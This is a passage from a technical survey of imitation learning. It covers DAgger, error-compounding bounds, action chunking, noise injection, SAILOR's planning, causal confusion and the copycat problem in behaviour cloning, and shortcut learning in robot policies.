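Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy by cloning.
2. Let the policy act, and save the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
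5. Repeat from step 2 for several rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

This is on-policy training, but the policy still learns to copy the demonstrator's choices. On-policy distillation is a related method for language models. The demonstrator can also take over a random share of the steps while the policy is collecting data, with a smaller share in each round. This helped slightly in the Mario experiment, perhaps because Mario otherwise fills the data with nearly identical states when he gets stuck. He travelled an average of 3,030 when the share halved each round and 2,980 without takeovers, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

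On the kart track, DAgger collected one lap of data, about a thousand points, per round. After five rounds its policy almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. With SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, the policy still fell off about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

The gains were smaller in a third experiment, on handwriting. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82 per cent of them right. When it also received the previous letter, which was always correct in training, its accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent. DAgger, which trained it on its own earlier guesses, reached 85.5 per cent. The words averaged about eight letters, so an error could affect only a few later letters.

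To see what the demonstrator's answers change in theory, imagine that the imitator acts for the first few steps of an episode and the demonstrator takes over for the rest. Moving the handover back one step at a time, from the start of the episode to the end, replaces the demonstrator with the imitator gradually. Adding up the losses from all these moves gives

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\hat\pi}\Big[Q_h^{\pi^\star}\big(x_h,\pi^\star(x_h)\big)-Q_h^{\pi^\star}\big(x_h,\hat\pi(x_h)\big)\Big]$$

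Each term compares the demonstrator's action with the imitator's in a state that the imitator has reached, assuming that the demonstrator handles everything afterwards. The term is zero when they agree. When they disagree, it cannot exceed the *recoverability parameter*, which Foster and colleagues define as

$$\mu=\max_{x,a,h}\Big(Q_h^{\pi^\star}\big(x,\pi^\star(x)\big)-Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x,a)\Big)_+$$

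The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. $\mu$ is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the imitator errs in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of the states it reaches itself, its total loss is at most $\mu H\varepsilon'$.

Cloning measures the error rate in the demonstrator's states but does not control $\varepsilon'$. DAgger trains on the imitator's states, and Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds at least one of the policies it produces loses no more than about $\mu H$ times the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected data, plus a constant. With $H=100$ and an error rate of 0.01, $\mu H\varepsilon'$ is 1 if $\mu=1$ and 100 if $\mu=100$. A loss of 100 is the entire reward, so the bound guarantees nothing when $\mu=100$.

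Whether $\mu$ is small depends on the task. Drifting twenty centimetres across a lane does almost no harm if a good driver then takes over. Passing the last petrol station adds 290 minutes in the earlier example, even if the demonstrator takes over one second later. Far-sighted decisions are often like this, because a decision needs foresight when a mistake would be hard to repair afterwards. DAgger can make such mistakes rarer, but it can't reduce the harm each one does.

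### How much of the growth is unavoidable

The classic argument concerns a policy with a given error rate, so it leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid the quadratic growth. Ross and Bagnell's example showing that their bound was tight does not settle this, because, as Rajaraman and colleagues observe, cloning solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration.

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore looked for a limit that applies to every algorithm. They consider tasks with $S$ possible states and a learner that has $n$ recorded episodes. For any learner, they show that there is a task in which its expected loss is at least a constant times

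$$\frac{S H^2}{n}$$

The difficulty comes from states that the learner has never visited. It has no information there about what the demonstrator would do or where any action leads, so it has to act arbitrarily, and the task can be built so that the resulting errors compound. This holds even if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and even if the learner can query the demonstrator throughout the $n$ episodes, as DAgger does. Plain cloning achieves the same rate, so querying does not improve the worst-case rate. In such tasks $\mu$ must be roughly as large as $H$, because otherwise the result would contradict DAgger's guarantee.

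If the learner has an exact model of how actions lead from one state to the next, an algorithm called MIMIC-MD can lower the loss to the order of $SH^{3/2}/n$ or better. This is an improvement of at least a factor of $\sqrt H$, which is ten for a task of a hundred steps. MIMIC-MD copies the demonstrator in every recorded state and uses the model in the remaining states to choose behaviour whose results match the recordings as closely as possible. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can get below the order of $SH/n$ in this setting.

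Foster and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about cloning with the log loss. Let $R$ be the largest total reward available in an episode, and suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and belongs to the finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a thousand candidates, two thousand recorded episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the imitator loses at most 4.2 per cent of $R$, whether the episodes have ten steps or ten thousand.

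The proof works with whole episodes. Let $p$ be the probability that the imitator and the demonstrator disagree at least once in an episode. They act identically until their first disagreement, so $p$ is the same whichever of them is in control. The imitator loses nothing in an episode with no disagreement and at most $R$ in any other, so its expected loss is at most $Rp$. The recordings give a direct bound on $p$, so the proof doesn't depend on what happens after the first disagreement.

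The classic calculation looks different because it holds $\varepsilon$ fixed while $H$ grows. An imitator that errs independently on 1 per cent of steps will disagree with the demonstrator in 63 per cent of hundred-step episodes. The probability that it matches twenty recorded episodes exactly is about two in a billion. The demonstrator's own policy is also a candidate and matches all twenty, so training should reject the imitator that makes errors. An error rate that would be disastrous in a long task is therefore easy to detect in long recordings.

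The two results agree once we count the candidates. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate rule for every step, so the demonstrator's action in a state at step 5 gives no information about its action in the same state at step 6. With $A$ possible actions, the logarithm of the number of candidates is then $HS\log A$. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $H$, and Foster and colleagues' bound also grows with $H^2$. If a single rule applies at all steps, the logarithm is only $S\log A$ and the bound grows with $H$. Practical imitators nearly always use the same network parameters throughout an episode, so this more favourable case applies to them, at least if the other assumptions hold.

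Those assumptions are hard to meet. If even the best available policy errs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's states, more data cannot remove that error, and the guarantee for cloning with a loss that counts mistakes again contains the term $RH\varepsilon$. Log loss avoids the factor of $H$ when the best policy is somewhat imperfect, but only if that policy is close to the demonstrator in a stricter sense that covers entire episodes. A random demonstrator is also harder to copy than a deterministic one. Foster and colleagues prove that when rewards can arrive at every step, the learner may need on the order of $H^2$ episodes even to choose between two candidate policies. This matters for copying human drivers and writers, who are hardly deterministic.

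Their experiments varied the horizon $H$ from 50 to 500 in two tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure with continuous joint controls has to walk to the right. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game with nine actions. They scaled rewards so that the demonstrator averaged 1 at every horizon. As $H$ grew, the imitator's loss hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. The improvement may be due to longer episodes containing more state-action pairs.

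These conditions favour cloning. The demonstrator was a neural network, and the imitator had the same architecture with new random weights, so some setting of those weights was certain to reproduce the demonstrator. There is no such guarantee when a network copies a person. The walking and shooting also change little, however long they last.

The results were less clear for generated text. A small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets with exactly $H$ more symbols, closing every bracket in the right order. One wrong symbol could make the whole string invalid. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator's loss increased with $H$. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer completions requiring a more complex policy. They report that the product of the sizes of the demonstrator network's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, also grew with $H$.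 In a driving game with obstacles, both the loss and this measure grew only mildly. The explanation fits the theory, but the measure is indirect, and longer completions were still harder to imitate in practice.

Foster and colleagues also give an example in which querying the demonstrator helps. In their two-step task, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second action can easily correct for a different first one. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a few episodes. The example is artificial, as they admit, but some real skills may be similar, such as salting soup, where a cook can taste the soup instead of copying every shake of the salt cellar.

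### When actions cannot match exactly

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the imitator matching the demonstrator exactly in most episodes. That is possible when the action is choosing a word or pressing a button. But a steering angle can be off by a thousandth of a degree, and some such error is almost certain at every step. The probability $p$ of at least one disagreement is then 1, so the bound $Rp$ doesn't rule out the imitator losing everything.

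In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) illustrate the problem with a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can estimate the function to within about $1/n$, yet the expected share of points where its estimate is exactly right can be zero. Simchowitz and colleagues show that such small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that seem especially tolerant of error.

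Their forgiving systems are *exponentially stable*, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die away quickly. If two runs start in states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and take actions $a_k$ and $a'_k$, then for some constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$,

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\|a_k-a'_k\|$$

The system has this property on its own and also when the demonstrator is controlling it. Nevertheless, there are families of such systems in which a learner can achieve an error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on the demonstrator's states, while any smooth, deterministic imitator must, on at least one of them, have an error in use of at least a constant times

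$$\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

Here $L$ limits how steeply the imitator's actions can change with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply they can change. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 at a hundred steps and 17,000 at two hundred, though the second term eventually caps the growth.

An imitator can make a stable system unstable, as a simplified example shows. A cart has a sideways offset $x$ from the centre of its track, which shrinks by 10 per cent per step if nobody steers. Depending on how the steering is wired, an action $a$ might give a new offset of either $0.9x+a$ or $0.9x-a$. The demonstrator knows the wiring and always steers by $0.15x$ in the right direction, which reduces the offset to $0.75x$. But if every recorded run stays exactly on the centre line, an imitator cannot tell from the recordings which direction is right. If it learns the wrong one,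 it turns an offset of $x$ into $1.05x$ at each step. An offset of one millimetre then grows to thirteen centimetres after a hundred steps, whereas without steering the cart would have returned to the centre.

This imitator could avoid the danger by never steering, but in the real construction an imitator that does nothing would copy the demonstrator badly in the recorded states. Any smooth policy the learner chooses either imitates poorly or destabilises one of two systems that the data do not distinguish. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from the recordings and returns a smooth policy, including reinforcement learning from fixed data. A learner that knew the system's dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

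In simulations of this deliberately difficult system, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. Doing nothing or acting at random produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, so both eventually did better than every learned policy. For systems that are unstable by themselves, Simchowitz and colleagues prove the stronger result that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error if it learns only from the demonstrator's recordings.

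The assumption of exact agreement therefore separates this result from Foster and colleagues'. For the same reason, the log-loss theorem does not really explain the good results in Walker2d, where the actions are continuous and the recorded demonstrator was deterministic. Those results show that a continuous task need not resemble the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works when the demonstrator's recorded states are spread widely enough, which suggests changing the data as well as the policy.

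### Action chunking and noise injection

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that roboticists already use. In *action chunking*, the imitator observes the state once, predicts the next $\ell$ actions, and carries them out without observing the state again. This can make the policy safer even though it ignores new information, because the trouble in the cart example comes from the imitator repeatedly reacting to its own growing error.

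Suppose the cart's imitator has the wrong direction but has correctly learned that the demonstrator's steering gets weaker by a quarter at each step, as the offset shrinks. From one look at an offset $x$, it steers by $0.15x$, then $0.15\times0.75x$, and so on. After $\ell$ steps the offset is

$$\big(2\times0.9^{\ell}-0.75^{\ell}\big)\,x$$

For $\ell=1$ this is $1.05x$, as before. Chunks of four steps just about stop the growth, and a chunk of eight reduces the offset to $0.76x$, because the cart's own stability has time to outweigh the bad steering. After 96 steps, an initial offset of one millimetre grows to about 108 millimetres without chunking but shrinks to 0.04 millimetres with chunks of eight.

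Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the system is stable without any control and the chunks are long enough, the squared error over an episode is at most a constant times the imitator's error on the demonstrator's states, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe how stable the system is and how sharply the policy reacts. The imitator must execute the whole chunk, since predicting eight actions but observing again after the first does not give this protection. They saw the same pattern in a difficult simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the predicted sequence had a smaller effect.

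Others have explained chunking as a way to encourage long-range planning, which would make it relevant to foresight. Zhang and colleagues' explanation doesn't involve planning, but it does require a stable system. Robot arms often get this stability from a fast low-level controller that holds the arm at a commanded position. Chunking isn't guaranteed to help in a system where an uncorrected error grows by itself, as when someone balances a broom on one finger.

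For unstable systems they recommend *noise injection*. The demonstrator chooses an action, and the machine adds a small random disturbance before executing it. The recording keeps the intended action and the slightly wrong state that the disturbance led to, so the next entry shows how the demonstrator corrects the error. In the cart example, a single push to one side would reveal the wiring. Unlike DAgger, this requires only one round of data collection, and nobody has to label the imitator's mistakes. The theory assumes smooth dynamics and a demonstrator who can bring the system back after a disturbance.

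Some of the runs must remain free of noise, because disturbances push the demonstrator's average path slightly off course, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs can reproduce this error however much data it has. Zhang and colleagues show that the unavoidable squared error can be on the order of $\sigma^4$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbance. They found that, with a mixture of clean and noisy runs and sufficiently large noise, cloning matched more elaborate interactive methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. On Humanoid, which has a more complicated body, simple noise gave more reliable results than DAgger, whose early policies may perform too badly to visit useful states.

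Adding small disturbances during demonstrations gives an imitator examples of small corrections only. Jitter in the steering can produce examples of how a driver returns to the middle of the lane, but no amount of it will produce examples of what the same driver would do with an empty tank 200 km beyond the last petrol station.

### Planning a way back

A more ambitious remedy is to enable the imitator to work out a recovery itself. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) argue that human time is the bottleneck in methods such as DAgger. Their system, SAILOR, uses the demonstrations and its own attempts to learn to plan, without human corrections.

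SAILOR begins with an ordinary cloned policy, which proposes the next eight actions. It also has a world model, and a reward model that scores predicted situations by how much they resemble the demonstrator's rather than the learner's own. A further network, the critic, estimates the score to be had after the eighth step. At each moment the system

1. takes the cloned policy's proposal and generates many small random changes to it, 256 at a time in training;
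2. predicts the outcome of each changed plan with the world model;
3. scores these outcomes with the reward model and the critic, and generates new changes close to the best ones;
4. carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then looks at the new situation and starts again.

SAILOR plans in the full sense. The cloned policy need not have been trained on a recovery from a missed grasp, so long as the world model can predict which movements would lead back to a situation like those in the demonstrations. From time to time, SAILOR also trains the cloned policy to copy the corrected plans, which is similar to a DAgger update with the planner in place of the demonstrator.

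Jain and colleagues compared SAILOR with a cloned diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They used twelve simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door and stacking blocks, with 50 trials for each of three random seeds. SAILOR did better in every task and with every amount of demonstration data. They then gave the cloned policy five to ten times as many demonstrations. Its performance levelled off after about 100, and with 200, roughly ten times SAILOR's number, it still did not match SAILOR.

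This result supports the idea that more examples of success are a poor substitute for knowing how to recover. The comparison is equal only in human effort, though. SAILOR practised in the simulator, spending about a fifth of that practice preparing its models before the planner took control, whereas the cloned policy learned only from recordings. Practice alone does not explain the whole advantage, because a reinforcement-learning method with a learned reward model but no world model performed worse even with five times as much practice.

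A planner can also exploit mistakes in its reward model, finding plans that score well but do not work. Jain and colleagues tested for this by increasing the number of candidate plans to eight times the number used in training, and success did not decline. Their reward model also identified subtle failures, such as a robot that grasped a tool correctly but narrowly missed the hook. The reward model learned what success looks like from the demonstrations, so SAILOR still copies the demonstrator's goals, but it plans its own recovery when it makes an error.

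## Causal confusion: learning the wrong reason for the demonstrator's action

An imitator can predict almost every recorded action correctly and still fail as soon as it takes control. This happens when it relies on a feature that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes.

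In one example, two identical networks learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives the view through the windscreen and of the dashboard, which includes a brake indicator light. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard drives well, but the other has learned to brake only when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after someone has braked, this network never starts braking.

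Suppose an hour of driving, recorded at ten frames a second, contains 60 stops of ten seconds each, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each stop and in the first frame after it, which makes 120 errors in 36,000 frames. It matches the driver's action in 99.7 per cent of frames. But if the rule controls the car and the light starts off, the car never brakes, even for a pedestrian.

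### Why held-out recordings do not expose the fault

De Haan and colleagues use a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Arrows run from the previous state and the previous action to everything in the present image, including the pedestrian's position and the brake light. An arrow also runs from the pedestrian to the driver's present action, but there is none from the light to that action. The light and the action are still correlated because they share a past cause. The pedestrian was already in the road a moment ago, so the driver braked, which turned on the light, and the pedestrian is still there, so the driver keeps braking. Such a common cause is called a *confounder*, and the light is a *nuisance variable*.

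Developers usually test a trained network on recordings kept out of the training data. This test cannot reveal the fault, because the human driver was operating the brake in those recordings too, so the light still matched the driver's actions. When the imitator drives, the light depends on the imitator's own previous action. The old correlation disappears, and only a policy that responds to the pedestrian still works.

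The usual notation for this distinction comes from the theory of causal inference. The expression $p(A\mid X)$ is the probability of action $A$ among the moments at which $X$ happened to hold. The expression $p(A\mid do(X))$ is its probability when someone sets $X$ from outside, which removes all the arrows into $X$ and keeps those that leave it. In the invented recordings, the driver is braking in 5,940 of the 6,000 frames with the light on, so

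$$p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})=0.99,\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=\tfrac{1}{6}$$

The second figure is the share of time the driver spends braking, because wiring the bulb to stay on would not change how often the driver brakes.

De Haan and colleagues treat any distribution shift in the state as an intervention on it, so a policy that models $p(A\mid do(X))$ correctly is robust to such shifts. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can model these probabilities correctly only if it has the correct causal graph, meaning that it relies on the true causes of the action and nothing else.

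If the image shows everything that influences the driver, then $p(A\mid X)$ and $p(A\mid do(X))$ are equal for every complete image that occurs in the recordings. A flexible network with unlimited data would therefore learn to brake for a pedestrian whether the light was on or off. But the hour of recordings contains only 60 frames that require braking while the light is off. The imitator most needs to get these frames right, yet they contribute very little to the average loss.

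### Giving the imitator its previous action

To test for the problem, de Haan and colleagues used tasks in which cloning normally works and added the demonstrator's previous action to the input. The tasks were:

- MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up speed by rocking back and forth before it can climb a hill
- Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot
- the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a small number in the picture indicated the previous action.

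The comparison policies had the same architecture and were trained on the same demonstrations, but they received either random noise in place of the previous action or the ordinary game image. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning.

All the imitators reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The rewards of those given only the ordinary input approached the demonstrator's as the amount of data grew, while those also given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator given the previous action predicted held-out actions better than the other one but played worse.

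MountainCar requires far-sighted behaviour because the car must first drive away from its goal to gain momentum. It succeeds only if it reverses direction at the right moments. An imitator that keeps repeating the previous action will match the demonstrator during each run up a slope but miss the turns.

The added number is artificial, but drivers do need to know about the recent past. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The demonstrator was the game's navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames from a thousand random routes. The networks received the view from the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed where the car had recently been. Wang and colleagues tested the policies at eight locations outside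 the training data.

| | Without the car's history | With the car's history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out data | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The history improved prediction but nearly doubled collisions. The same thing happened when the overhead plan always had north at the top, with collisions rising from 2.46 to 6.60 per 100 metres. The demonstrations already included recoveries from random disturbances, so this form of noise injection did not prevent the problem.

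De Haan and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. Their theory predicts this pattern, but the collision rates varied widely between runs, and the experiment did not identify which feature the network wrongly relied on. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the result to overfitting to the demonstrator's data.

### The copycat problem

A network that receives two successive camera frames can often infer what the demonstrator did between them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that many reported cases of causal confusion arise because the policy infers the previous action in this way and repeats it. Its example is a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts the whole recording correctly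 except for the moment when the driver releases the brake, but when it controls the car, it never sets off.

An imitator can learn to repeat the demonstrator's previous action, which Wen and colleagues call the copycat problem. They expect it when successive actions are similar and the input reveals the earlier ones. It is especially damaging when the behaviour to be copied is far-sighted, because a far-sighted decision often appears in the recording as a break with what the demonstrator was doing before. Suppose a driver holds a steady course for two hours and then turns off for the last petrol station. At ten frames a second, the recording has about 72,000 frames. Copying the previous action works in nearly all of them, but it fails in the frame where the turn begins, and the loss gives that frame no extra weight.

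Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six simulated movement tasks. They removed speeds from the input, so an imitator needed at least two observations to work out how it was moving. They trained policies on pairs of observations, then tried to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrators' in all six tasks. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. Imitators tended to earn less reward in tasks where they were more predictable relative to their demonstrators. One simulated walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

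Withholding past observations is a poor solution, because in five of the six tasks imitators with two observations did better than imitators with one, though they still scored much lower than the demonstrator. Wen and colleagues therefore kept the history and tried to remove only the misleading part. Their network has an encoder that converts the observations into an internal summary $e_t$ and a decoder that chooses the action $a_t$ from that summary. Another network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the summary, and the encoder is trained to make this difficult.

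If the encoder removed everything related to the previous action, it would also lose information that the decoder needs, because the next action is usually similar. The adversary therefore receives the correct next action as well. The encoder then tries to increase

$$H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t,\,a_t)$$

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains when both the summary and the next action are known. It gains nothing by removing information that the two actions share. A further penalty limits the total amount of information in the summary.

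The complete method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the demonstrator earned 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, where the demonstrator earned 2,428. It helped little in Humanoid, where the imitator earned 671 and the demonstrator 4,963. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvements yet with images as input.

Choosing between policies by validation loss can select the worse one. In Hopper, a version of the method with the adversary but without the information penalty earned more than twice as much reward as ordinary cloning, even though its error in predicting held-out actions was more than ten times as large.

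### Finding the cause by intervention

A standard statistical test can fail to identify the true causes from the recordings alone. The test checks whether a feature still provides information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried it in MountainCar, where two of the three inputs, the car's position and speed, were true causes. By themselves, the causes provided 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable provided 0.654. Once the previous state and action were known, all three provided less than 0.03 bits, so none would count as a cause under this test. The test fails because the previous state and action completely determine the car's current position and speed, which therefore add no information.

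De Haan and colleagues therefore use experiments to choose between possible causes. They begin by training a single network that contains a policy for every candidate graph. If the state has $n$ features, a graph is a list $G$ of $n$ ones and zeros, where a one means that the feature may influence the action. The network receives the list, along with the state in which every feature marked zero has been blanked out:

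$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its one or zero. Training draws a new random list of ones and zeros each time, so the network learns to imitate as well as it can from any subset of the features. In the car example, one subset would include the pedestrian but exclude the light.

The next stage, *targeted intervention*, finds the best list in one of two ways. The first is to let the policies act, select the states in which they disagree most, and ask the demonstrator what to do there. For example, it would be useful to ask about a state in which a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. DAgger also queries the demonstrator about states that the imitator has reached, but this method needs fewer answers because they only have to distinguish between graphs.

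The second way needs no demonstrator. It runs the policies for whole episodes and compares their total rewards. With 30 features there are more than a billion graphs, so the method assumes that each feature makes a separate contribution to a graph's score:

$$p(G)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i\Big)$$

It then has to estimate only $n$ weights. After each episode it updates them, and it tries graphs with high scores more often.

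In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the correct causes and bring rewards close to those of an imitator without the misleading input. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, reached similar rewards in Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes. Asking the demonstrator also worked in both tasks. DAgger needed hundreds of answers from the demonstrator to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

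The main difficulty is that the method needs separate features, while a camera provides pixels. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues used another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which already reduced performance somewhat. Trial runs then removed the effect of the misleading number in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but asking the demonstrator did not help. To test how much the separation of features matters, they mixed the three MountainCar inputs by a random rotation. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs and from −140 to −165 when it questioned the demonstrator. When Wen and colleagues applied the method to their own version of Hopper with 100 trial interactions, it earned 145, about half as much as ordinary cloning. They believe it failed to separate the features.

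Choosing graphs by reward also means training is no longer consequence-blind, because the policy's results determine which version is kept. A real car would have to drive with some of the wrong graphs before they could be ruled out.

### Recording what the demonstrator looked at

Demonstrators can also provide information about causes while being recorded. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked the eyes of people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. Their method turns the player's gaze into a map of the important parts of each image and, during training, penalises the network when its activity is concentrated elsewhere. The network does not need gaze data when it plays.

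The map for each frame also includes, with less weight, where the player looked shortly before and afterwards. Later gaze is useful because people often look at things that are about to become important. This might help an imitator notice what a far-sighted player was preparing for, provided it was already visible.

GABRIL improved on ordinary cloning's scores by an average of 13.0 per cent across the games. When a number in the image indicated the previous action, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the improvement was 27.1 per cent. Combining GABRIL with an earlier method that uses gaze to decide which parts of the network to switch off at random during training raised this to 32.7 per cent. Even so, GABRIL only partly repaired the damage. In 11 of the 15 games, it scored lower with the misleading number than ordinary cloning did without it.

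Banayeeanzade and colleagues also recorded 71 minutes of human driving in a simulator. GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on routes from the recordings and by 8.5 per cent under new combinations of weather and lighting. The researchers point out that people sometimes look at irrelevant things and that they did not design the method for the copycat problem. A gaze map can direct a network's attention from the dashboard to the road, but it does not prevent the network from inferring the previous action from two views of the road.

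A teacher can give a robot reasons more directly. In *CIVIL*, by Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), the teacher attaches markers to the objects that matter and describes the action in words. Without this help, a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl. They report that robots trained this way did better than the alternatives, especially in new situations, and that people needed less time overall to teach them. Both methods depend on demonstrators being able to reveal their reasons, which is harder when the reason is something they remember or expect than when it is an object in view.

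### Robots that need to remember

Robots still face the problem that Wen and colleagues described. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, studied tasks that are impossible without memory. In one, a simulated robot enters the code 1112134 on buttons whose positions change every episode. To choose the next button, it has to know how many it has already pressed. The imitators did worse on such tasks than a policy given this information directly, but they did not fail as badly as earlier research suggested.

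One reason was action chunking, in which the imitator learns to predict several actions at a time. Sobol Mark and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could predict the number of presses from the network's internal features. When they moved from the demonstrator's recordings to the imitator's own attempts, the classifier's error grew 7.2-fold if the imitator had been trained with chunks of 10 actions, but only 2.9-fold with chunks of 50. Training with chunks of 50 helped even when the robot carried out only 10 actions before taking a new observation, whereas the benefit that Zhang and colleagues found in stable systems required the robot to execute the whole chunk. A plausible explanation for the benefit of training with longer chunks is that repeating the last action is a poor way to predict the next 50.

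Sobol Mark and colleagues then tried to fix this by also training the image encoder to predict the number of presses. This improved its estimates on new demonstrations. But on the imitator's own attempts, their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. A network that learns to predict the right fact may still rely on clues that are present only in a demonstrator's smooth performance.

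They conclude that the main problem is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce only a small fraction of them. Their own system uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to find key events such as a button press. The policy receives only the images of those events, so its input is nearly the same for a clumsy attempt as for a smooth one. In tests on real robots, the system's success rate was 70 per cent higher than the best alternative's. But someone has to define the key events for each task in advance.

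Researchers agree less about other remedies. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that recent diffusion policies often have the opposite fault and rely too little on past actions. They trained the policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, and report a threefold improvement in performance. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that predicting past actions did not always help, and that some of the gain came from training the image encoder on short histories and then freezing it. Sobol Mark and colleagues, however, found that freezing the encoder substantially reduced performance. The three groups used different tasks and architectures, which may explain some of the disagreement. In September 2026, *Workspace Models* still listed causal confusion and copycat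 behaviour among the risks of giving robots long histories.

### Whether more data solves the problem

A larger dataset helps only if it includes cases where the true cause and the features that usually accompany it occur separately. Another thousand hours from cars with working brake lights would contain the same correlation between the light and braking, but a few hours from a car with a broken bulb would weaken it. A large dataset can also be imbalanced. *CausalVAD* (2026) notes that simple straight driving dominates nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, and that models can learn from it to drive straight by default.

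In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate projects. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from a different part of the collection. The policies had apparently relied on the look of the scene and ignored the instruction.

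Their explanation is that each project has its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Within one project, the camera position may have nothing to do with the task, but in the combined data it reveals which project an episode came from, and therefore which tasks are likely. Suppose two projects of equal size have no tasks or camera positions in common. Xing and colleagues measure the resulting link between task and camera on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that it equals

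$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ measures the variety within the projects, as the sum of the entropies of tasks and camera positions in both. If each project has one task and one camera position, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera alone is enough to identify the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, in every combination, $C$ is 8 bits and the link falls to one third. Sharing tasks or camera positions between projects can weaken it further.

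Experiments in simulation supported this analysis. Models generally relied less on shortcuts when each part of the data was more varied, or when the parts were more similar to each other. But the wrong kind of variety made things worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten and gave each task its own position, one model's success rate with new combinations fell to zero.

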